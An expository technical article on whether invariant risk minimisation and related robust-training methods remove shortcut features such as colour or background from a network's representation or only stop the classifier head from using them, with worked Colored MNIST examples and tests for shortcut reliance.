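# Whether invariant risk minimisation and similar methods remove shortcut features or only hide them from the classifier

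## Shortcuts, invariant training and what "removed" can mean

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a machine-learning model on data from several settings so that its predictions rely on cues that work the same way in all of them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a remedy for shortcut learning, the tendency of neural networks to solve a task through an easy cue that happens to go with the right answer in the training data. IRM and related methods can keep predictions reliable when such a cue becomes misleading, but this does not show that the network has removed the cue. The features it computes may still contain the cue while the last layer gives it no weight, and a later change to that layer could make predictions depend on it again.

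Arjovsky and colleagues use the example of a classifier for pictures of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by telling green landscapes from beige ones. It then fails on a cow on a sandy beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, found a similar failure in a commercial image tagger, which reported a cow with 0.99 confidence on an Alpine pasture but did not list "cow" among its top five labels for cows on a beach. They also trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at ten locations in the American Southwest. It got 19% of new images from those locations wrong, and 41% of images from locations outside its training data.

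*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly at new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia fairly well from that because some hospitals had more cases than others.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. The cue behind such a rule is a shortcut feature, often called a "spurious feature". It predicts the label in the training data, but its link to the label can weaken or reverse elsewhere. A core feature, such as the shape of the animal, keeps its link to the label across all the conditions considered. Any difference between the training data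 and the data a model is later used on is a distribution shift, and the shift that matters for shortcuts is a change in the link between cue and label. Ordinary test scores don't show how a model will perform after such a change. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes how models that rely on shortcuts can be accurate on average yet no better than guessing where the correlation is absent or reversed.

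### Training on several environments

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the data and minimises the average loss, which grows as predictions get worse. Predicting from either grass or horns lowers that average, and nothing in the objective favours horns.

Arjovsky and colleagues keep the data in separate environments, each from one set of conditions, such as one country or one hospital, because pooling discards information. Suppose green pasture appears behind 80% of the cows in one country and 90% in another. The pooled pictures show only a strong link between cows and green. Comparing the two countries shows that the strength of this link varies, while the link between a cow's shape and the label "cow" stays the same.

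It is easier to see what a training method can do with this variation if we divide the network into an encoder and a head. The encoder, which is nearly all of the network, turns an image or a text into a vector of numbers called the representation. The head is a single linear layer that computes each class score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that ERM often produces an encoder that represents both the core feature and the shortcut. In these cases, the poor predictions come from a head that puts too much weight on the shortcut.

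IRM aims to find a representation on which the same head is the best one in every environment. If the representation contains the green background, the best head for the 90% country gives it more weight than the best head for the 80% country, so no single head is best in both. A representation of the animal's shape alone has no such conflict. IRMv1, the version used in practice, approximates this requirement with a penalty computed only from the network's final output.

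Three other methods pursue related aims:

- GroupDRO, from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimises the loss of whichever labelled group currently fares worst, for example cows without grass.
- VREx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), adds a penalty on the variance of the loss across environments.
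- Domain-adversarial training, from Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, trains the encoder against a second classifier, so that this classifier cannot tell from the features which data source an input came from.

The VREx paper distinguishes invariant predictors from invariant representations. An invariant predictor relies on features whose relationship to the label is the same in every environment, while an invariant representation has the same distribution of features in every environment. IRM and VREx aim for invariant predictors. Domain-adversarial training aims for invariant representations, so it acts on the features directly. It tries to make the environment an input came from unreadable from those features, but that environment need not be the shortcut.

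### Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA

The standard small-scale test of these methods is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They construct each example in three steps:

1. The image gets a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. A random flip with probability 0.25 turns this into the final label, which therefore agrees with the shape of the digit 75% of the time.
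3. The digit gets one of two colours, red or green, according to the final label, with a further random flip. The flip probability is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.

Colour thus agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test. It is a better cue than shape during training but usually indicates the wrong label at test time. The noise in the second step matters because without it a network could classify every training image correctly from shape alone.

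The construction also shows why an invariant representation can still contain a shortcut. About half the digits are red in each training environment, so if an encoder passed on only colour, which is the shortcut, a domain classifier would perform at chance.

Later work still refers to the accuracies that Arjovsky and colleagues reported in 2019. The last row below is calculated from the set-up, for two training environments of equal size.

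| Model | Training environments | Test, colour reversed |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal rule that reads only shape | 75% | 75% |
| Rule that reads only colour | 85% | 10% |

ERM performs much like the colour rule. IRM's accuracy is almost 17 points lower than ERM's in training but nearly 50 points higher in the test, where it comes within about six points of a network trained without colour.

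Much of this gain might not survive if settings were chosen without data from the test environment. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as standard on this task to choose settings with validation data from the test environment, and notes that earlier works also picked their hyperparameter ranges by looking at test performance. The VREx paper also reports results on the version of Colored MNIST in DomainBed, a benchmark suite, with settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments. ERM scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. The 2019 figure is best read as showing that an invariant solution exists and that IRM's objective can reach it. The benchmark is still in use, and *GRIT* (2025) keeps the same flip probabilities.

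Waterbirds is one of two photographic data sets that recur in this literature. Sagawa and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, and the task is to say whether a person's hair is blond. Gender is the shortcut, since 94% of the images of blond people show women (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*). Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

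With so few counterexamples, a model that relies on the shortcut can still have high average accuracy. The usual measure is therefore worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut value where the model does worst. With standard settings, the ERM models of Sagawa and colleagues averaged 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but their worst-group accuracies were 60.0% and 41.1%.

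### Removed, ignored or used

A shortcut can be in one of three states in a trained network. It is *removed* if the representation does not contain it. It is *ignored* if the representation contains it but it does not affect the prediction. It is *used* if it affects the prediction.

Two tests help determine whether a shortcut has been removed or only hidden from the classifier. One is to change only the shortcut in the input and see whether the prediction changes. On Colored MNIST, this means repainting a red digit green. The other is to freeze the encoder and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the shortcut from the representation.

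| State | Prediction changes when the shortcut changes | Probe can read the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | no | no |
| Ignored | no | yes |
| Used | yes | yes |

Repainting can distinguish a shortcut the classifier uses from one that it ignores or that has been removed. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020), a study of toxicity classifiers, ran a similar test by adding a sensitive attribute directly to the input. ERM's accuracy fell by about 10–15% and IRM's by about 2%, so IRM's predictions depended on the attribute far less, though still a little. Because predictions stay the same whether a shortcut is ignored or removed, distinguishing those two cases requires examining the representation.

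Accuracy under a reversed correlation also cannot show whether the encoder has removed a shortcut feature or the classifier head only ignores it. Let *s* be the shape of a digit and *c* its colour, each either +1 or −1, and let the sign of the score decide the class. Suppose one encoder outputs (*s*, *c*) and its head has the weights (1, 0), so the score is 1·*s* + 0·*c* = *s*. Suppose another encoder outputs *s* alone and its head has a weight of 1, so the score is again *s*. These two networks give the same answer on every image. Both score 75% in training and 75% in the reversed test, and they would have equal accuracy on any other data set.

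But they differ in what a new head can make them do. If the two-number encoder is given a head with weights (1, 2), the score becomes *s* + 2*c*, which always has the same sign as *c*. The network then follows colour, with 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test, even though the encoder hasn't changed. No head can make the network follow colour when the encoder outputs shape alone.

A probe would show whether the encoder has removed colour or the classifier only ignores it, provided that colour and label are uncorrelated in the probe's data. In the pooled training images, colour agrees with shape 67.5% of the time because both correlate with the label, so a probe could predict colour well above chance even from an encoder that represents only shape.

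Real networks behave like the two-number encoder often enough for this to matter. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained only a linear head on a frozen language encoder, and IRMv1 still beat ERM in all nine tests with a reversed shortcut. Both methods used the same features, so any shortcut information in the encoder was still there. Similarly, the 66.9% result from 2019 is evidence that colour had lost most of its influence on the output, but not that the network had stopped representing colour.

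A successful probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information it detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image models that count objects. At certain positions in the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately, but swapping in activations from another image no longer changed the prediction.

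The same study found the opposite in middle layers, where swaps flipped predictions even though probes recovered little. A failed probe is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one, because the shortcut may be present in a form that the probe cannot read. Amnesic probing is one way to test directly whether a model uses information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes it as deleting the information that a probe has found and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

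The literature's vocabulary does not distinguish between these states. The VREx paper says that VREx and IRM "learn to ignore" colour, and presents a table of accuracies. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) also speaks of ignoring colour, but its evidence is a plot in which the red and green versions of a digit land in almost the same place. Because the plot shows the features themselves, it suggests that colour was removed, but it does not prove it. The plot uses t-SNE to reduce the features to a few dimensions, which mainly preserves which points are neighbours, so a small but consistent difference between red and green could be lost.

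A claim that a shortcut has been removed must also specify a layer, usually the last one before the head, because the head receives only that layer's output. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcut learning is spread through the whole network, with shallow layers contributing most to encoding the shortcut and deep layers contributing most to the loss of core features. A cue missing from the last layer may therefore still be present in earlier layers, and retraining more than the head could make it usable again.

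## Which layer the training objective constrains

Strict IRM, the original form of the problem, constrains a representation, but IRMv1 constrains only the network's final output. A network can therefore satisfy IRMv1 while its last hidden layer still contains the shortcut in full.

### Strict IRM and its equivalent condition

Arjovsky and colleagues write Φ for the representation and *w* for the head. The risk Rₑ is the average loss in environment *e*, and *w*∘Φ is the predictor that first applies Φ and then *w*. Strict IRM is the problem:

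minimise Σₑ Rₑ(*w*∘Φ) over Φ and *w*,

provided that, in every training environment *e*, no other head on Φ has a lower risk than *w*.

This is a two-level problem, because checking a single candidate for Φ means finding the best head in each environment.

For the usual losses there is an equivalent condition that needs no search over heads. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, give the proof. Under squared loss, the best output for inputs with representation *h* is their average label, E[Y | Φ(X) = *h*]. Under logistic loss with labels ±1, the best output is a fixed increasing function of that same average. One head can therefore be the best in every environment only if

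E[Y | Φ(X) = *h*] is the same in every environment,

for each value *h* that occurs in more than one of them. In the cow example, take all the pictures that share a given set of feature values. The proportion of cows among them must be the same in both countries.

The invariance condition applies to whichever layer we call Φ, and the IRM problem does not specify that layer. Kamath and colleagues use this freedom in one of their proofs. If *w*∘Φ satisfies the condition, the same predictor also satisfies it when we treat its whole output as the representation and make the head the identity function. Strict IRM therefore constrains a hidden layer only if we designate that layer as Φ in advance.

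### From strict IRM to IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues reach the practical version in four steps.

First, a penalty replaces the hard condition. It measures how far *w* is from being the best head in environment *e*, and a factor λ sets its weight relative to the ordinary loss.

The second step is to choose a measure of how far the head *w* is from optimal in each environment. With a linear head and squared loss, one could solve for the best head in each environment and take its squared distance from *w*. *Invariant Risk Minimization* shows why this fails with a small example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes the shortcut, X₂. The representation is (X₁, *k*·X₂) and the head is (1, 0). Setting *k* = 0 removes the shortcut. At any other value, however small, the best head compensates with a weight on X₂ proportional to 1/*k*, so the distance grows without bound as *k* approaches 0, the solution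 IRM is meant to find. The distance also shrinks as *k* grows, so minimising it would favour amplifying the shortcut.

Whatever the penalty, a new linear head can undo any rescaling of a feature by a nonzero factor *k*. A shortcut at a thousandth of its original size is therefore as available to that head as one at full size, and rescaling removes the shortcut only if *k* = 0.

The authors use the gradient of the risk with respect to the head instead. For squared loss this gives the penalty

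‖E[ΦΦᵀ]*w* − E[ΦY]‖²,

which is zero exactly when *w* is the best head and which changes smoothly with *k*. The gradient has one entry per feature. Each entry is the average product of that feature with the prediction error, so it differs from zero if a head could lower the loss by changing that feature's weight. At this stage the penalty still depends on every feature in the representation.

However, smoothness could let even this stronger penalty fall close to zero with the shortcut still in place. In the example, the contribution of *k*·X₂ to the penalty is proportional to *k*². Shrinking the shortcut to a hundredth of its size cuts that contribution to a ten-thousandth, and a head can recover the shortcut with a weight 100 times larger.

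Third, they fix the head at some non-zero vector. If training could change both the features and the head, it could multiply the features by a small number γ and divide the head by γ, driving the penalty towards zero without changing the predictions. Fixing the head prevents this without restricting the range of predictors, because a change in Φ can make up for any change in *w*.

The last step follows from that freedom. If any non-zero vector will do, then so will (1, 0, …, 0). The prediction is then simply the first feature, and the head multiplies all the others by zero. The authors remark on this themselves: only the first component of the representation would matter. They call it an apparent paradox, since a method for learning representations seems to have lost interest in all but one coordinate. Their answer is that the other coordinates are unnecessary for describing the predictor.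 They let Φ output a single number and set the head to the scalar 1.0. This gives IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (d/d*w* Rₑ(*w*·Φ) at *w* = 1.0)² ] over Φ.

In strict IRM, Φ can stand for the encoder, but in IRMv1 it stands for the whole network from image to score, including the actual classifier head. The multiplier 1.0 is used to compute a derivative, and training never changes it. In the paper's sample code, the optimiser receives only the parameters of Φ. If the network has several outputs, the same 1.0 multiplies all of them.

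Grunenwald and colleagues explicitly distinguish a frozen encoder that produces 768 numbers per text, a trainable linear head that turns these numbers into scores, and a dummy scalar that multiplies the scores. The Φ in their penalty is the head applied to the encoder's output, and training can change only the head.

The IRMv1 penalty measures whether the loss in an environment would fall if all the scores were scaled slightly up or down. It is one number per environment, however many features the last hidden layer has.

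Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, rewrite strict IRM and IRMv1 as conditions on the output *o* alone. For squared loss, strict IRM requires E[y | *o*] = *o* at every value of *o* in every environment. IRMv1 requires only E[*o*y] = E[*o*²], a single average per environment. IRMv1 is therefore weaker than strict IRM even at the output, and in some data it admits a predictor that uses the shortcut. Neither condition includes the layers below the output.

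### What a zero penalty guarantees

Theorem 4 in the 2019 paper is the authors' justification for the scalar head. It covers linear models, where Φ is a matrix, *w* a vector of head weights and *v* = Φᵀ*w* the resulting weights on the inputs. It has two parts:

1. Some Φ and *w* exist that produce *v*, with *w* the best head in every environment, if and only if *v*·∇Rₑ(*v*) = 0 in every environment.
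2. The matrices Φ for which this works are those whose null space is orthogonal to *v* and contains all the gradients ∇Rₑ(*v*).

The null space of Φ is the set of input directions that Φ maps to zero. It must contain each environment's gradient ∇Rₑ(*v*), which is the direction in which changing the weights alters the risk fastest. If Φ kept any part of that gradient, adjusting the head's weights along it could lower the risk in environment *e*, so *w* would not be the best head. Formally, the derivative of the risk with respect to the head is Φ∇Rₑ(*v*), which is zero only if Φ maps the gradient to zero.

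IRMv1 enforces only the first part. For a linear predictor, the derivative in its penalty is exactly *v*·∇Rₑ(*v*), and the objective does not require deleting directions. A zero penalty thus guarantees that *some* representation exists on which the predictor would satisfy strict IRM with a linear head. The network's output is always one such representation, but a zero penalty does not determine whether its last hidden layer is another.

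Kamath and colleagues prove a related result: a scalar head and a linear head on *d* features admit the same set of invariant predictors. Their proof constructs the *d* features by multiplying the single output by a fixed vector, so every feature is a copy of the same number, up to scale. A trained network can make the same predictions with *d* features that contain much more information, and the equivalence doesn't cover those features.

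The original evidence for invariance comes from the network's output score, where the penalty is also applied. For Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the probability of the label against this score, *h*, separately for each environment. The curves for IRM were closer together than those for ERM, though they still diverged at extreme scores. The paper also writes the score as Φ(x), following the IRMv1 notation. Kamath and colleagues describe a network that passes a small image through hidden layers of between 64 and 511 units to produce this single number. The plot shows that the score is nearly invariant, but it gives no information about the hidden units.

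### A worked example with shape and colour

The two-feature encoder from the previous section can show the difference numerically. Let *g* be the shape of the digit, *c* its colour and *y* the label, each either +1 or −1. Then E[*gy*] is the share of images in which shape and label agree minus the share in which they disagree. In Colored MNIST, shape agrees with the label in 75% of images, so E[*gy*] = 0.5. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in the first environment, which gives E[*cy*] = 0.6, and in 90% in the second, which gives 0.8. Shape and colour are independent given the label, so E[*gc*] is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 in the first environment and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in the second. Kamath and colleagues use this two-bit model as an abstract version of the benchmark. The loss is half the squared error.

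Suppose the encoder outputs (*g*, *c*). The best head (*w*₁, *w*₂) in an environment solves two equations:

*w*₁ + E[*gc*]·*w*₂ = 0.5

E[*gc*]·*w*₁ + *w*₂ = E[*cy*]

| | Colour agrees 80% | Colour agrees 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight on shape | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Best weight on colour | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Average label when *g* = +1, *c* = +1 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Average label when *g* = +1, *c* = −1 | −0.14 | −0.50 |
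| Gradient of the risk at weights (0.5, 0) | (0, −0.45) | (0, −0.60) |

The best heads differ between the two environments, so strict IRM rejects this representation. Comparing average labels leads to the same conclusion, because an image with shape +1 and colour −1 has an average label of −0.14 in one environment and −0.50 in the other. If the encoder output only *g*, the average label would be 0.5 for *g* = +1 and −0.5 for *g* = −1 in both environments, and the best head would be 0.5 in both.

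IRMv1 can be applied to the output. ERM on the pooled data gives an output of about 0.29*g* + 0.60*c*. The loss would be lowest with this output multiplied by 0.92 in the first environment and by 1.07 in the second, so the penalty is positive. For the output *o* = 0.5*g*, the penalty term E[*o*²] − E[*oy*] is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 in both environments.

No other useful linear output has a zero penalty here. Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, supplied the general derivation, which Kamath and colleagues include in their appendix. Write the output as *v*₁*g* + *v*₂*c*. Zero penalty requires

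*v*₁² + *v*₂² + 2E[*gc*]·*v*₁*v*₂ = 0.5*v*₁ + E[*cy*]·*v*₂

in each environment. Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves 0.2*v*₁*v*₂ = 0.2*v*₂, so either *v*₂ = 0 or *v*₁ = 1. With *v*₁ = 1, the equation reduces to *v*₂² = −0.5, which has no real solution. With *v*₂ = 0, the only possibilities are *v*₁ = 0 and *v*₁ = 0.5. The zero output has a loss of 0.5 and the output 0.5*g* a loss of 0.375, so a large λ leads to 0.5*g*. (If shape agreed with the label more than about 85% of the time, two further solutions would exist, and both use colour.)

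For the classifier, 0.5*g* is the right answer. Kamath and colleagues calculate that its loss stays at 0.375 in the test environment with reversed colours, while the ERM solution's loss rises to 0.985.

The penalty does not force the encoder to remove colour. On the representation (*g*, *c*), the head (0.5, 0) outputs 0.5*g* and has a penalty of exactly zero, even though the representation still contains colour in full. A new head trained on data from the second environment would put a weight of 0.21 on *g* and 0.71 on *c*.

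At the weights (0.5, 0), both gradients in the last row of the table point along colour. By Theorem 4, a constraint on this layer would therefore have required the representation to delete the colour direction to satisfy strict IRM with this predictor. The vector penalty from the second step of the derivation, applied to the two features with the head (0.5, 0), is 0.45² ≈ 0.20 in one environment and 0.60² = 0.36 in the other. The scalar penalty, which differs only in the layer at which one takes the derivative, is zero for the same network.

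### Strict IRM does not demand independence from the shortcut

Strict IRM, applied to the last hidden layer, removes the colour shortcut in Colored MNIST, but this does not show that it removes shortcuts in general. It works here because colour follows the label after the random flip. Colour therefore contains information about the label that shape lacks, and a head on (*g*, *c*) can exploit it.

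We can generalise the example by writing *a* for E[*gy*] and *b* for E[*cy*]. At the best shape-only predictor, the gradient along colour is −*b*(1 − *a*²), which shrinks in magnitude as shape comes closer to determining the label and reaches zero at *a* = 1. In that case, the second part of Theorem 4 requires no deletion. The best head on (*g*, *c*) is (1, 0) in every environment, however strong the shortcut is, so strict IRM accepts a representation with colour fully intact.

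Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call core features "fully informative" when the rest of the input provides no further information about the label. They analyse a two-bit case of this kind, in which the core feature determines the label and the shortcut is a noisy copy of the core feature. The representation that passes on both bits unchanged satisfies the constraint. With classification error as the loss instead of squared error, the constraint does not determine the head either. Every classifier whose weight on the core feature exceeds the absolute value of its weight on the shortcut makes no training errors and therefore satisfies the constraint. Those with some weight on the shortcut can fail when the shortcut takes values outside the range seen in training, even if there are infinitely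 many training environments.

Core features that fully determine the label are probably the more common case in practice. Ahuja and colleagues argue that most human-labelled data sets have them, because people label the object and ignore the background. Waterbirds is an example, since the bird's species determines the label. Ahuja and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on a version of Colored MNIST in which colour adds no information about the label beyond what shape provides. IRM did no better than ERM on that version, although it did on the original. The VREx paper makes the same point more generally, noting that if the relation between the whole input and the label is the same in every environment, the raw input is already an invariant representation.

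This can happen even when the labels are noisy. An appendix to the 2019 paper describes a case where a random flip changes some labels but only the mix of inputs varies between environments, and the full input still passes the invariance test. The result depends on whether the shortcut provides any information about the label once the core feature is known.

Even in the noisy two-bit model, strict IRM allows some dependence on colour. Kamath and colleagues list every representation it accepts there. Besides a constant and shape alone, the list includes the product *gc*, which records whether shape and colour match. Repainting the digit changes this feature. It still satisfies IRM's condition because the average label is zero for both values of *gc* in both environments, which also makes it useless for prediction.

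Full independence from colour would be the wrong goal. Shape and colour are correlated in the training data, so a representation statistically independent of colour there would also have to lose information about shape.

Some later methods respond by limiting how much information the representation may contain. Ahuja and colleagues combine the invariance condition with an information bottleneck, a constraint that favours representations with less information. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) similarly proposes choosing, among the features that satisfy the invariance condition, those that share the least information with the input. Unlike the IRMv1 penalty, both additions act on the representation.

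### Where GroupDRO, VREx and domain-adversarial training act

GroupDRO and VREx work with losses only. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), which uses GroupDRO as its final training stage, writes the objective with the encoder E and the head H as separate parts. GroupDRO averages ℓ(H(E(x)), y), the loss of the head's output on the encoder's features, within each group and minimises the worst weighted combination of these averages, and the objective has no term for E(x) alone.

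GroupDRO's effect on the classifier depends on the choice of groups. In the worked example, if the groups are the two training environments, the best linear head on (*g*, *c*) is (0.35, 0.49), which is the optimum for the first environment. Its loss is 0.26 in the first environment and 0.18 in the second, and no other linear head has a lower worst-case loss. The classifier then relies more on colour than on shape. This agrees with a result in the 2019 paper that, under mild conditions, minimising the worst environment's loss leads to the same kind of solution as minimising some weighted average of the environments' losses. If the groups are instead the four combinations of label and colour, the best head is (0.5, 0), which gives the same output as IRMv1, 0.5*g*. In both cases the encoder can keep colour.

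VREx penalises differences between the environments' losses. In the example, the ERM solution has losses of 0.27 and 0.17. The output 0.5*g* has a loss of 0.375 in both environments, so the variance is zero, and a very large penalty weight leads to this output. Both losses are higher than under ERM, a tradeoff that *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* says the method sometimes requires. The paper also states that VREx does not rely on explicitly learning a representation whose relation to the label is the same everywhere.

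Domain-adversarial training does constrain the features, but it doesn't constrain colour on its own, because colour has the same distribution in both environments. The pair (*g*, *c*) differs between environments only in how often shape and colour agree, which is 65% of the time in one and 70% in the other. The best possible domain classifier would be right 52.5% of the time, so the training puts little pressure on an encoder that outputs this pair, and the encoder could relieve that pressure by dropping either shape or colour.

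Requiring features to have the same distribution in every environment can also be too strong a constraint. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two environments in which 50% and 90% of the labels are positive. If the features have the same distribution in both, the classifier must predict positives at the same rate in both. If that rate is 50%, it can be right at most 60% of the time in the second environment. A conditional variant matches the features separately for each label. It would exclude colour in Colored MNIST, where the colours of digits with the same label differ between environments, but it would fail if the mix of digits changed between environments.

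The table applies each condition to the encoder (*g*, *c*) with the head (0.5, 0), a network that ignores colour without having removed it.

| Method | What it constrains | Result for this network |
|---|---|---|
| Strict IRM on the last hidden layer | The best head on the features, in each environment | Rejected |
| IRMv1 | The effect of rescaling the output | Zero penalty |
| GroupDRO, groups by label and colour | The largest group loss | Optimal |
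| VREx | The variance of the losses | Zero penalty |
| Domain-adversarial training | The distribution of the features | Almost no penalty |

A constraint on the output or the loss can still change the encoder. Unless the encoder is frozen, the gradients of the penalty pass back through the whole network, and training may well weaken or delete the colour feature. But the objective doesn't distinguish between removing colour and ignoring it. Suppose the encoder passes on colour with strength *k* and the head gives it the weight *u*, so the output depends on colour only through the product *ku*. The IRMv1, GroupDRO and VREx objectives then have the same value whether the encoder removes colour (*k* = 0) or the head ignores it (*u* = 0).

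Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) argue in *BiasFlow* that methods that reweight examples or groups place no explicit constraint on the representation. These methods change how much each example or group counts in training, so the encoder can still represent the shortcut even as the classifier becomes more robust. High worst-group accuracy, they write, does not by itself guarantee that the encoder has become invariant.

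## Checking whether the classifier still uses the shortcut

If a shortcut affects the classifier's predictions, the representation must contain it. Whether training has removed the shortcut is therefore only worth asking once we know that the classifier doesn't use it. Three tests can help check for use: reversing the shortcut's correlation with the label in the data, editing the shortcut in the input, and deleting it from the features while keeping the original head. Each test can miss a shortcut that is still in use, and networks trained with IRM do not always pass them.

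### Reversing the correlation

The most common test measures accuracy on data where the shortcut points to the wrong label, as colour does in the test environment of Colored MNIST. It needs no access to the network's features. A large fall in accuracy is good evidence that the classifier uses the shortcut, if nothing else about the data has changed.

High accuracy is weaker evidence, because accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls. Suppose a network outputs 0.625*g* + 0.33*c*, where *g* is again a digit's shape and *c* its colour. The sign of the output always matches the shape, so reversing the colours leaves accuracy unchanged. But a digit with shape +1 scores 0.96 in one colour and 0.29 in the other, and a system that acted only on scores above 0.5 would treat the two differently. The average loss would reveal this dependence on colour.

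Middling accuracy is ambiguous too, because a classifier that guesses at random gets 50% on reversed data, while one that reads only colour gets 10%. Some of the ERM models in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* overfitted so badly that they were guessing on the reversed data, which made them look better than models that had learned the shortcut. The paper therefore excludes any setting where the loss on held-out data differed too much from the training loss.

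### Editing the shortcut in the input

Editing only the shortcut, as in the repainting test, is more direct. *Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) measures the resulting change in predicted probability (ΔProb). *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) instead reports the percentage of test images whose predictions are vulnerable to a change in the shortcut. ΔProb is more sensitive because it also captures changes in confidence that don't change the predicted class.

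Kumar and colleagues found that higher accuracy does not always mean less reliance on a shortcut. In one task, models predicted the sentiment of tweets, and the shortcut was the author's race. The researchers had the language model GPT-3 rewrite the race-specific information in each tweet. The method with the best average accuracy across groups tries to detect shortcuts automatically and then trains on edited examples, but its predictions depended on race more than ERM's did. On a synthetic text task, IRM relied on the shortcut less than most other methods but had lower accuracy across groups.

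The average should use the absolute value of each change in score, because positive and negative changes can cancel. For example, a classifier might output 0.5*g* + 0.2*gc*, where *g* is shape, *c* is colour, and *gc* is +1 when they match and −1 when they don't. Switching the colour from −1 to +1 raises the score by 0.4 for one shape and lowers it by 0.4 for the other. If both shapes are equally common, the signed average is zero even though colour affects every score.

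The main difficulty is changing the shortcut without changing anything else. Repainting a digit is easy, but a rewritten tweet may also differ in tone or length, and a pasted background may leave visible edges. The prediction could then change for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. The result also applies only to the kinds of input that were edited, which matters for a failure described below.

### Projecting the shortcut out of the features

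When nobody can edit the input cleanly, it may be possible to edit the representation. This is a simple form of the amnesic probing mentioned earlier. Suppose the shortcut corresponds to a direction in the representation *h*, given by a vector *u* of length 1. Projection replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*u*·*h*)*u*,

which has no component along *u*. With the original head weights *w*, the score changes by (*w*·*u*)(*u*·*h*). If *w*·*u* is zero, the head ignores that direction. It is important to keep the original head here, because a new one would show what the features make possible and not what the classifier currently does.

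The check depends on finding the right direction. A natural choice is the difference between the average representations of the two colours. With the encoder (*g*, *c*), this works if shape and colour are uncorrelated in the data, since the difference then points along (0, 1). In the pooled training data of Colored MNIST they are correlated, with E[*gc*] = 0.35, so the difference points along (0.35, 1). Projecting out this direction would change the scores of the head (0.5, 0), even though that head ignores colour, because the projection also removes some of the shape information.

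The test can also miss a shortcut the classifier uses. If the representation contains the product *gc*, the product's average is the same for both colours when shape is balanced, so the difference in averages doesn't include it. A head with some weight on *gc* would still depend on colour after the projection, which editing the input would reveal.

### Evidence from toxic comments

The toxicity study applied these tests to real text from Civil Comments, a collection of comments on online news articles that people had labelled for toxicity and for the groups they concerned. For each of four identities, the researchers built environments with the same correlation strengths as in Colored MNIST, so that comments about the identity were mostly toxic in the training data and mostly non-toxic in the test data.

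A pre-trained language encoder converted each comment into a vector, and only a logistic regression was trained on top. IRM could therefore change how much the classifier relied on the identity, but not whether the vectors contained it.

To test whether IRM did better because it relied less on the identity, they added the identity to the input as an explicit extra feature and trained both methods again. If a method relies on the identity, making that feature easier to read should lower the method's accuracy on the reversed data.

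| Identity | ERM | ERM, identity added | IRM | IRM, identity added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 48.2% | 38.8% | 58.1% | 56.0% |
| Muslim | 48.6% | 40.2% | 57.0% | 55.5% |
| LGBTQ | 55.7% | 41.3% | 60.5% | 58.4% |
| Neurodiverse | 63.0% | 47.0% | 62.5% | 56.8% |

These are the drops of about 10–15% for ERM and 2% for IRM mentioned earlier. The exception is the neurodiverse group, where IRM started with no advantage and lost 5.7 points.

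This experiment compares separately trained models, so it measures how much weight each method gives to a shortcut that is easy to read. It doesn't directly measure to what extent the original models inferred the identity from the text. Flipping the added feature in a single trained model would be a cleaner test of whether the model uses that feature.

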